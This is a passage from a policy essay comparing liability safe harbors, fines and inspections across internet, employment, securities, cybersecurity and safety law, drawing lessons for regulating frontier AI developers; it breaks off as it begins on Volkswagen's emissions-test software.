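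Its competitor Prodigy, by contrast, screened messages with software and had "board leaders" delete those that broke its guidelines. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont sued over posts on a Prodigy message board, and in 1995 a New York court ruled that this moderation made Prodigy a publisher. The judge emphasized that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024).

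Prodigy was worse off than CompuServe because it had moderated its message boards. AI developers similarly complain that keeping safety test records exposes them to legal risk.

Congress wrote Section 230 partly to overturn the Prodigy ruling. It contains two main protections:

- A service can't be treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided.
- A service isn't liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable.

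The second protection covers moderation directly. The first is much broader, and a service receives it even without moderating anything or acting in good faith. Neither applies to federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) defined the scope of the first protection. An anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had no connection to the shirts. Zeran received threatening calls and complained to AOL, which took the advertisement down, but a similar one soon replaced it. Zeran argued that AOL was liable as a distributor once it knew about the advertisements.

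A federal appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, and that holding services liable for material they knew about would push them to restrict speech and discourage them from moderating. Most other federal appeals courts adopted this reading. A site could therefore lose its protection by ignoring a complaint about a pirated song, but not by ignoring one about a libel.

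### What services did without conditions

Most large services moderated heavily anyway. In *The New Governors* (2018), the law professor Kate Klonick attributes this largely to money, because a company that hosts material its users find repellent may lose those users and the advertising revenue they bring. Section 230 let companies moderate without becoming liable as Prodigy had.

Commercial pressure has limits, though, because an owner who is willing to lose money can ignore advertisers. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and cut its moderation staff, many advertisers left, and Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The company, now called X, kept its looser approach to moderation.

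The pressure is also weaker when the victim isn't a valuable customer. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr, alleging that an ex-boyfriend had used fake profiles to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. He said Grindr had done nothing useful about roughly 100 complaints. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his suit in 2019. In an earlier case, a girl said an older user had assaulted her after they met on MySpace, but she couldn't sue over the site's lack of basic safety measures.

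Because judges dismissed these cases early, no court decided whether Grindr or MySpace had been careless. Defenders of immunity tend to overlook this drawback. Early dismissal also keeps a company's internal records private.

Section 230 doesn't protect services from every claim. In a 2010 study of the case law, David Ardia found that more than a third of claims survived a Section 230 defense. Courts have allowed some claims about a company's own conduct, including one that Snapchat's "speed filter" encouraged users to drive recklessly. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

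None of this shows how services would have behaved without Section 230, and lawsuits are a poor guide to typical behavior because they feature the worst incidents. But commercial pressure worked better on problems that users and advertisers could see. It should therefore discourage AI developers from releasing a rude or unreliable chatbot much more than from taking a small risk of a catastrophe that would mostly kill people with no connection to the company.

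### Early dismissal or reasonable care

Defenders of Section 230 value it partly because it can end lawsuits early. The Congressional Research Service cites Ardia's finding that almost all the federal decisions came before trial. Defenders fear that without early dismissal, a small forum might be unable to afford even a lawsuit it would win, so it would delete anything that drew a complaint. The record of copyright takedowns suggests that this fear is reasonable.

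In August 2026 a federal appeals court made early dismissal harder by ruling in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warns that services will have to fight long, expensive lawsuits as a result. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that courts had already been narrowing the law for several years.

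Critics want services to earn Section 230's immunity. In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes propose limiting it to services that take reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses. An amendment proposed by Senator Warner's office would make the immunity an affirmative defense and remove it where the service had accepted payment to make the speech available. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* has a category for bills that would impose a duty of care or another obligation in exchange for immunity.

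A reasonable-care condition would be a big change for Grindr, but it would do little for AI developers, because a careful developer should already win a negligence case. The condition would mostly change who has to prove that the developer was careful. A safe harbor for AI needs more specific conditions, such as particular tests or an outside audit, to give developers something new in exchange for safety work.

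### What happened when Congress cut the immunity back

Backpage was the largest American site for buying and selling sex. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred a lawsuit by trafficking victims who said the site had made choices that helped their traffickers. Congress responded in April 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which removed the immunity for certain sex trafficking claims and made it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly contributes to sex trafficking.

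Some services immediately closed whole sections. Craigslist shut its American personal ads, including ordinary dating ads, within days of the bill passing Congress, and said it couldn't take the risk without jeopardizing its other services.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had barely used the new crime. By March 2021 they had brought one case under its aggravated provision, and no victim had received restitution or damages. From 2014 through 2020 they brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled such platforms, mostly under older racketeering and money laundering laws. A GAO official said in Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call FOSTA useless after three years, but agreed that it hadn't led to many prosecutions.

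Meanwhile, many platforms moved overseas and the market split among many sites. The FBI found it much harder to identify victims and traffickers, partly because foreign sites often didn't answer legal requests for information, as Backpage generally had.

FOSTA may not be the main cause of these changes. Federal authorities seized Backpage five days before the act became law, and the GAO concluded that it couldn't separate the effects of the two events. The seizure also shows that prosecutors could already shut down the worst offender, because Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal charges.

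For *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online. About 72% said their finances had become less stable after FOSTA and the loss of Backpage, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was small and not random, so the percentages may not hold for sex workers generally. But Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* concludes from several studies that FOSTA probably put sex workers at greater risk, because some lost the sites they relied on and had to work on the street.

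FOSTA imposed severe penalties but listed no precautions that would keep a lawful service safe, so leaving the market was the easiest way for a service to protect itself. An AI law written the same way, with prison terms for "facilitating" biological weapons and no guidance on testing, might likewise push careful developers out of biology while less careful ones moved abroad.

### Germany's fines

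Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, applied fully from January 2018 to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and most other unlawful posts within seven days. It could be fined up to €50 million for failing to run an adequate complaints system, but not for a single wrong decision. A network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months.

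Opponents expected networks to delete almost anything that drew a complaint, since the act set no fine for removing lawful posts. The first reports don't support the strongest version of that prediction:

| First half of 2018 | Items reported | Share removed or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | about 265,000 | 11% |
| YouTube | about 215,000 | 27% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% |

These percentages don't rule out over-removal, because outsiders couldn't check the individual decisions. The networks also checked posts against their own rules before checking them against German law, and they may have tightened those rules to avoid fines.

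A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, examined comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels. About 99% of the deleted comments in Germany were legal, but the share was also above 87% in France and Sweden, and page owners can delete comments for any reason. The study therefore shows that lawful comments are often deleted, but not how much of that NetzDG caused.

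The evidence of benefits is somewhat better. Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared German and Austrian Twitter users in *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021) and found that hateful language in German tweets about migration fell relative to Austrian ones after the law took effect, while tweets on other subjects didn't change. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found in a 2022 paper that attacks on refugees also fell more in places where the far right had a larger following on social media. The effect was modest, and something else could have changed in those places at the same time, but the result suggests that the threat of fines had some real benefit.

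Facebook reported few NetzDG complaints because it made the complaint form hard to find and left out reports made through the ordinary reporting button, which most people used instead. In 2019 German authorities fined it €2 million for publishing incomplete figures. Legislators who require AI developers to report incidents should expect similar behavior, since a developer can also lower its count by defining incidents narrowly or by making it hard for employees and users to raise them.

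### The EU's combination of immunity and fines

The Digital Services Act, which largely replaced NetzDG in 2024, combines a safe harbor with penalties. A host isn't liable for a user's unlawful post if it doesn't know about the post or removes it quickly after finding out. A host doesn't lose this protection just because it voluntarily looks for unlawful material, which deals with the Prodigy problem.

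Every year, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the serious risks that their services create, take reasonable measures against them, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine these platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue.

| What the platform does | Section 230 | NetzDG as first enacted | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
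| Ignores complaints about unlawful posts | Usually owes nothing | Could owe a fine for systematic failures | Can lose immunity for those posts and owe a fine |
| Removes lawful posts | Usually owes nothing | Owed no fine | Must give reasons and offer an appeal, or can owe a fine |
| Never assesses its risks | Owes nothing | Owed nothing | Can owe a fine, if it is one of the largest platforms |

The Commission issued its first fine, €120 million, to X in December 2025. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that its advertising archive was too unreliable for researchers to use. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the violations, according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

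X is also asking an EU court to cancel the decision, and the U.S. Justice Department has applied to support X (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Most frontier AI developers are also American, so the Commission could face similar pressure when it enforces the AI Act. Enforcement could also be too slow, since the investigation of X took two years and an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

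The €200 million fine against the shopping site Temu in May 2026 is more relevant to AI safety because it punished a poor risk assessment. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and hadn't properly examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. The Commission didn't accept the document Temu produced as a real assessment. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparably clear power to penalize a developer that publishes a vague safety framework and follows it.

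In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to analyze its platform, check whether its precautions work, and study how sellers manipulate its features, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. The €200 million fine was about 0.4% of the 2024 revenue of PDD, Temu's parent company, so the prospect of further penalties probably mattered more than the amount. In July the Commission had fined AliExpress €550 million, its largest penalty under the act so far, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods (Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*).

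These fines have produced promises, but it is too early to know whether they have made the platforms safer. Yearly assessments don't guarantee that platforms will become safer. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026) reported that the risk from scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments of Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta had failed to put in place adequate measures against fake accounts posting scams in bulk. Meta can still contest the findings. If they hold up, they will show that Meta identified the same danger year after year without doing enough about it, despite compulsory audits and the threat of a 6% fine.

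### Whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text

Section 230 protects a service only against claims over information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is its provider. A chatbot's developer seems to fit that description, because the model writes the answer. The developer could argue that the user's prompt and other people's writing in the training data determined the output, but this looks weak when the model makes a false accusation that appears in neither.

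American courts haven't settled whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it wouldn't, but the court decided the case without ruling on Section 230. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that year to exclude generative AI explicitly, but Congress didn't pass it. In October 2026, Addicting Info's *Section 230 explained* still said only that the law "may not" cover generated text. Under German law, a court in Munich treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own words and temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims about two publishers, as Techdirt reported.

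If American courts extended Section 230 to generated text, developers would be immune from many claims over what their models write, even if they took no precautions. A state safe harbor with stricter conditions would then add little protection.

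## Do safe harbors for having a compliance program produce real compliance?

Several American laws protect firms for having an internal program to prevent some harm. These laws are the closest precedents for shielding AI developers that publish a safety framework. The best evidence on whether such programs work comes from employment law. Nearly every large employer adopted the programs that courts came to reward, but harassment remained common, and some of the programs seem to have made things worse.

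### The harassment defense

Kimberly Ellerth, a salesperson at Burlington Industries, said that a manager named Ted Slowik had repeatedly harassed her and threatened to hold back her career. Slowik never carried out the threats, and Ellerth got a promotion. She knew that Burlington had a policy against harassment, but she didn't complain to anyone in authority until after she quit.

The Supreme Court's *Burlington Industries, Inc. v. Ellerth* (1998) and a companion case, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, made employers liable for harassment by supervisors even when the employer wasn't negligent. They also created an affirmative defense. If the supervisor didn't fire or demote the employee, or take some similar official action, the employer can escape liability by proving two things:

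- It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly.
- The employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure or to avoid the harm in some other way.

The court wanted to encourage employers to adopt anti-harassment policies and effective complaint procedures. The defense it created is stricter than Illinois's SB 3444, because the employer has to prove that it took reasonable care, and a policy alone doesn't prove that. Warshawsky also points out that an employee who properly reports the harassment can defeat the defense.

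However, Feldblum and Lipnic (2016), in *Report of the Co-Chairs of the EEOC Select Task Force*, found that roughly three in four people who experienced harassment never talked to a supervisor, manager or union representative about it. They feared that nobody would believe them or that they would suffer retaliation. Under the *Ellerth* rule, an employee's failure to use a complaint procedure normally satisfies the second part of the employer's defense. An employer whose procedure nobody trusts may therefore have a stronger defense than one whose employees report harassment, unless the judge asks why victims stayed silent.

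The defense can end a case before a jury hears it. In a lawsuit that reached the Eleventh Circuit (2003), a federal appeals court, the trial judge found a genuine dispute over whether a supervisor had unlawfully harassed Luanne Walton, but still ruled for the employer without a trial because of this defense.

### What the programs did to harassment

By 1997, 95% of American companies had grievance procedures for harassment and 75% had mandatory training, according to Kalev (2020). The Supreme Court was therefore mostly rewarding companies in 1998 for what they already did, and SB 3444 would do the same.

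Early surveys of federal workers showed no drop in reported harassment as training spread. Harassment training was almost unknown in 1980, but three-quarters of federal workers had completed it by 1987. In both years, 42% of women said they had experienced at least one of six specific forms of harassment in the previous two years. By 1994, four-fifths of workers knew how to file a grievance, and 44% of women reported harassment. Training can raise reported rates by teaching people to recognize harassment, though less so when a survey asks about specific behavior.

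*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) is the most detailed study. It followed 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002 and compared each workplace before and after it adopted a program. Because harassment is hard to measure, the study used women's share of management jobs as a proxy, on the reasoning that harassment makes women quit. The results depended on the type of program and on how many managers were already women.

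| Program | Fewer than 6.7% of managers were women | More than 37.5% of managers were women |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | Fewer Black, Hispanic and Asian American women in management | More Hispanic women; possibly fewer white women |
| Training for managers | About 16% more white women | About 14% to 16% more Black, Hispanic and Asian American women |
| Training for all employees | No clear improvement | Fewer white women |

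The 16% is a relative increase, so if white women held 5% of management jobs, their share would rise to about 5.8%.

Dobbin and Kalev think the two kinds of training have different effects because they treat participants differently. Manager training teaches people to watch for trouble and step in, while employee training mostly lists forbidden behavior and treats men as suspects. In laboratory studies, the men most inclined to harass sometimes scored worse after this kind of training. Grievance procedures may backfire because complaining is risky. In one survey of federal workers, 66% of those who complained faced retaliation.

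Women's share of management is an imperfect measure because it also depends on hiring and promotion. A company might start training its managers just when it becomes friendlier to women in other ways. Dobbin and Kalev controlled for many other personnel policies and found that diversity training for managers didn't have the same effect, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their data also cover only four years after the *Ellerth* decision, so they are evidence about the effects of the programs rather than the legal defense.

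Even so, the findings count against a rule that rewards employers just for having a program. An employer could cite a grievance procedure in court whether the procedure was helping women or driving them out.

### How judges came to accept the paperwork

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analyzed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of policies and procedures that an employer hadn't discriminated.

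Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data to measure how much this hurt employees. They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge treated a policy as evidence for the employer without examining whether it was adequate. In one such case, the policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and didn't promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged the first defect but ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

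Judges accepted without examination about half of the policies and procedures they considered relevant. Each one accepted this way cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, almost as much as one the judge had examined and found adequate. For an employee with an average chance of winning (43%), one such policy would lower that chance to about 20%.

Judges may have cited policies to justify decisions they had already made. Krieger and colleagues still found the effect when they compared opinions by the same judge, so it doesn't just reflect some judges' hostility to employees. They also found it in rulings on whether to end a case before trial, when judges aren't supposed to draw inferences against the employee. This second check is less convincing, because a judge who wanted to end a weak case could ignore that rule.

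Almost all of these opinions came before the *Ellerth* defense, and no discrimination statute required employers to adopt these policies. Judges had created an informal safe harbor on their own. Similarly, a developer facing a negligence suit in California could show the court the safety framework it published under SB 53, and a judge with no background in AI might take it as proof of reasonable care. Legislators could reduce this risk by specifying in the statute that a framework is not evidence of care unless the developer also shows that the framework worked.

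The figures also give reason to doubt that courts can police a shield for AI. In the earlier example, a shield worked only if lawyers exposed paper compliance more than 60% of the time. If judges examined only half of the frameworks presented to them, lawyers could not reach that rate.

### Cosmetic compliance and the replies to it

The strongest general criticism of these rules is Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, published in 2003 after the Enron scandal. American law reduces a firm's liability if it has an "effective" compliance program, in areas that include securities, health care, the environment and criminal sentencing. But the outward signs of an effective program are easy to copy, and a court can't easily tell whether a program works, especially after something has gone wrong. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a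 program that looks effective and keep breaking the law.

Krawiec adds that safe harbors can hurt honest firms too. If courts treat firms harshly for lacking the usual codes, hotlines and training, a firm has to buy them even if it already prevents misconduct in better ways. In AI, a small developer with careful engineers might have to hire a compliance department to produce the same documents as its larger rivals.

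Krawiec concedes that most managers probably want to prevent violations and that compliance programs aren't inherently bad, but objects to making liability depend on those programs.

Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), which Krawiec criticizes, favored lower penalties for firms with compliance programs. A firm that investigates its employees may uncover crimes that it will then have to pay for, so without some reward it may prefer not to look. AI developers have the same worry about their test results. But this argument supports rewarding firms for what they find and report, rather than for having a program.

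Yockey (2012) defends the kind of cooperative regulation that Krawiec distrusts, but for foreign bribery. Yockey agrees that current enforcement encourages static programs that can't deal with changing risks, but would fix this through more collaboration and experimentation between regulators and firms. That seems sensible if the regulator learns enough from the collaboration to tell a program that works from one that only looks like it does, but otherwise Krawiec's objection still stands.

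The most useful reply comes from a 2006 employment study, cited by Krieger and colleagues, in which some programs did increase the number of women and minorities in management. These programs had concrete goals, and somebody held the employer to account for meeting them. For example, some federal contractors had agreements with the government that set timetables for hiring and promotion. Diversity training and networking programs, which had no such targets, did little. So the same employers could produce real change when an outsider checked the numbers.

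### Warnings to investors

Congress tried a different condition in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Investors often sued companies whose forecasts had turned out wrong, which gave executives a reason to say little about the future. The act protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make it wrong. Several appeals courts have held that the act protects even a company that knew its forecast was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can still sue.

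In a 2001 paper, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and found that more of them published sales and earnings forecasts in the year after the act. Technology stocks also boomed that year, so the act may not explain all of the increase.

Companies gave better warnings when they were more likely to be sued. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Nelson and Adam Pritchard found that companies at high risk of lawsuits listed more risks, revised their warnings more from year to year, and wrote them more readably. Those at low risk did worse until the SEC made risk disclosures compulsory in 2005, and then they largely caught up. This suggests that the safe harbor worked on the companies most exposed to liability, but that the others needed a mandate.

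Courts haven't been very good at telling specific warnings from boilerplate, though in 2004 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss a suit against the medical company Baxter, partly because its warnings seemed to have stayed the same while its risks changed. A 2021 study by Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticize risk disclosures that were long and full of boilerplate. A company's lawyers would reasonably respond by making its disclosures longer and adding more boilerplate.

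None of these studies measured whether investors were misled less often. An AI developer's equivalent of a boilerplate warning would be a statement that its models "may pose severe risks", which is true of every frontier model and doesn't identify which tests a particular model failed.

### Cybersecurity standards

Since November 2018, Ohio businesses have had an affirmative defense against tort claims that poor security caused a data breach. To use it, a business must have created, maintained and complied with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's 2021 law protects businesses only from punitive damages, as does a 2025 Texas law for companies with fewer than 250 employees.

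The Ohio law is better than SB 3444 in one respect, because outsiders write the standard. But NIST's framework lets each organization decide how much security it needs, and the law doesn't require anyone to inspect the program before a breach.

No good study appears to have tested whether any of these laws reduced breaches, or even persuaded companies to adopt a standard. Such a study would be hard to do because many companies follow these standards anyway to satisfy customers or insurers, and because the number of known breaches depends on how many the companies detect. The effect may well be small, since victims of a breach often struggle to prove that it harmed them, which leaves businesses with little liability to escape.

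State legislators have nonetheless kept copying the idea. There are no results to cite, so anyone who calls these laws a successful model for AI is relying on how many states have passed them.

### Government review of anti-terrorism products

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies worried that lawsuits would ruin them if they sold a bomb detector that missed a bomb. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002. The Department of Homeland Security examines a particular product or service under the Act and decides how much legal protection its seller gets.

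The act has two main levels of protection:

- *Designation* caps the seller's liability at an amount of insurance that the department sets. The department considers, among other things, whether the product is effective and whether the seller would withhold it without protection.
- *Certification* adds a presumption that the seller isn't liable at all. For this, the department has to review the design and conclude that the product will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use.

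A victim can overcome the presumption by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in what it told the department. A seller that significantly changes the product has to go back to the department or risk losing its protection.

The department has approved a wide range of products and services, from screening equipment to stadium security. No one knows whether this has made anyone safer, because large terrorist attacks are too rare for anyone to compare products that have protection with products that don't. The protection is also largely untested, since it applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that an attack was an act of terrorism. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the venue, claimed protection because its security contractor had a certification. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800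 million before any court ruled on the claim.

### Who looks at the results

The four rules differ most in whether anyone outside the firm tests what its precautions achieve.

| Rule | What the firm has to show | Who checks, and when | Effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment defense | Reasonable care, and an employee who unreasonably didn't use it | A judge, after a lawsuit | Some programs seem to help and others backfire |
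| Securities safe harbor | Meaningful warnings | A judge, after a forecast fails | Unknown |
| Ohio's cybersecurity defense | A program that follows a recognized standard | A court, after a breach | Unknown |
| SAFETY Act | A product that works and is safe | Federal officials, before they grant protection | Unknown |

Nobody has shown that the SAFETY Act prevents attacks, so we can't conclude that it works and the other safe harbors don't. Employment law offers better evidence for outside testing, because programs with targets that the government checked did more than programs without such targets. The SAFETY Act does show that officials can examine whether a product works, at least one like a metal detector, before granting protection from liability.

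A frontier model is harder to examine than a metal detector because people use it for millions of different tasks and its developer may update it every few weeks. Officials could still test it for particular dangers. For biological weapons, their own experts could try to get past the model's safeguards. If the safeguards held, officials could grant protection only for harms of that kind. Checking that the developer's framework has a section on biological risk would take an afternoon, but a developer could pass that check even if its model were dangerous.

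Testing before release would also reward developers for honesty when it is more useful. Under a SAFETY Act for AI, a developer that hid a failed test from the reviewers would risk losing all its liability protection. If it disclosed the failure, the reviewers could ask for a fix before anyone used the model.

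## Do fines and inspections make firms safer?

Fines and inspections can make firms considerably safer when regulators can measure violations and keep checking for them. The best evidence comes from paper mills and dangerous workplaces. Reviews that average results across many kinds of corporate crime find much weaker effects. Penalties can fail when firms treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, or learn to pass the regulator's test without taking the precautions.

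### Fines on paper mills

American paper mills discharge waste into rivers under permits that limit how much of each pollutant they can release in a month. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large mills using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their own discharges every month, so the researchers could see violations even when no inspector had visited.

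In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Mills that weren't fined improved almost as much as the one that was. The statewide effect shrank to about 27% in the second year.

Regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000, while the mills committed 423 violations. That is about $2,700 per violation, which is very little for a large mill. Shimshack and Ward think the fines still worked because mills don't know how strict their regulator is and learn from what happens to their neighbors. A fine may also bring bad publicity and harsher treatment next time.

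Formal warnings and orders that cost the mills no money had no detectable effect. An additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine, though regulators already inspected each mill about once a year. The size of the fine mattered less than whether there was one. The results imply that doubling the fine would cut violations by only about 7%.

Shimshack and Ward found no sign that fines led mills to falsify their reports. Employees who did so could go to prison, and mills didn't report significantly more violations when an inspector was present. But that comparison would miss a mill that cleaned up its discharge only for the inspector's visit.

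Regulators also didn't impose fines at random times. A fine may follow an unusually bad period, after which violations would have fallen anyway. The study controls for each mill's usual record and for general trends, but it can't completely rule this out.

### Random inspections of workplaces

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency hadn't chosen.

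Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, according to Levine's testimony to Congress (2012). The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of injuries in employers' logs. Inspectors often make employers keep better logs, which can raise the number of reported injuries even as a workplace becomes safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

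The US Department of Labor rates the study's causal evidence as only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they had to build their own comparison group, and inspectors had some discretion to skip workplaces. It is still better evidence than most on this subject.

The study can't show whether firms improved because they feared a penalty or because the inspector pointed out hazards they had missed. The difference matters for AI because an inspector can probably teach a frontier developer less than they can teach a small factory owner.

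Levine also discussed OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt workplaces with good safety records from routine inspections. Members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but they need a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Even if the program did nothing, firms whose injuries fell by luck would qualify and make it look effective. A voluntary safe harbor for AI could also look successful without making anyone safer, if it mostly attracted developers that were already careful.

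### Press releases about violations

In 2009, OSHA began sending press releases to local news outlets and trade publications whenever a workplace's penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to measure the effect of publicity. Workplaces just above and just below it had received similar penalties, but OSHA issued press releases only about those above it.

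After a press release, other companies within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to a summary by the American Economic Association (2020). They also had fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. That figure may not be very stable, since the estimate in Johnson's 2017 draft was "at least 40", but even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

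Workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, probably because bad publicity gives workers more leverage only if they are organized enough to use it. Most AI researchers don't have unions, but they are hard to replace and can easily leave for a competitor, so publicity about safety violations might still give them some leverage.

### Why reviews of corporate crime find weaker effects

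*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of studies on pollution, financial crime, workplace safety and other offenses. It found no consistent deterrent effect from punitive sanctions alone, whether in studies of individuals, companies or whole regions. Inspections and other regulatory policies had mixed effects. Only combinations of several kinds of measures had a consistent effect, and it was small, with a correlation of about 0.11 at the company level.

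A follow-up, *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), was somewhat more favorable to regulators. It analyzed 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only type of measure that had a significant deterrent effect on its own.

These reviews don't show that fines fail. Most of the averages in the 2014 review came from fewer than ten studies and were very imprecise. For one group of five studies on punishing companies, the plausible effects ranged from a huge reduction in crime to a huge increase.

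The studies also measured different things. Many compared firms that had been punished with firms that hadn't, which can hide a real effect. Suppose a fine reduces violations from 3% to 1% at every mill in a state. A researcher who compares the fined mill with its neighbors will find no difference and may wrongly conclude that the fine did nothing. Shimshack and Ward detected the effect because they compared the same states over time.

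Detection rates also differ by offense. A paper mill reports its discharges every month, but bribery and price-fixing can stay hidden for years, so executives may reasonably expect to get away with them. Stricter enforcement also uncovers more crime, so it can appear to increase crime when researchers count only the crimes that officials discover.

In the reviews, studies with weaker designs tended to find stronger deterrence, so the many studies that favor penalties but lack good comparison groups shouldn't count for much. This criticism applies less to the research on random inspections and on OSHA's press release cutoff.

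The individual studies are also consistent with combined measures working better. A fine has little effect unless someone detects violations, and publicity can extend that effect to other firms. But Simpson and colleagues couldn't tell whether combining measures caused the better results or the studies of combinations differed in other ways.

### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000). They studied ten private daycare centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay whenever parents picked up their children late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began fining parents 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for arriving at least ten minutes late.

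Before the fine, the centers that introduced it averaged 8 late pickups a week each. With the fine, the average rose to about 16. The centers dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the average over the next four weeks was about 19. The four centers without a fine saw no similar increase.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine showed parents the worst that could happen if they were late. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have worried that the center would eventually expel the child. Afterward, parents knew that lateness cost 10 shekels, less than a babysitter charged for an hour.

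In a later online survey experiment that described a similar daycare, fines made people less likely to say they would be late. A French city that fined late parents also got a different result, but it charged more for longer delays and could exclude children as a last resort.

Daycares are very different from AI companies. A fine may relieve any guilt parents feel about keeping a teacher waiting, while a company's lawyers probably already think of small fines as costs. The daycares also detected every late pickup, but no AI regulator could detect every violation.

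Still, the idea that a fine reveals the worst consequence may explain why small fines worked on paper mills but not on parents. A mill that saw its neighbor fined learned that the regulator was stricter than it had thought, while the parents learned that the daycare was more lenient than they had feared. California's $1 million maximum fine could have either effect on AI developers. If the attorney general brought a case soon after a violation and publicized it, other developers might expect more trouble to follow. If the only case ended in a quiet settlement, they might conclude that violating a safety framework costs about $1 million.

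### Volkswagen's emissions software

Firms can also avoid penalties by cheating on tests, as Volkswagen did. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests.

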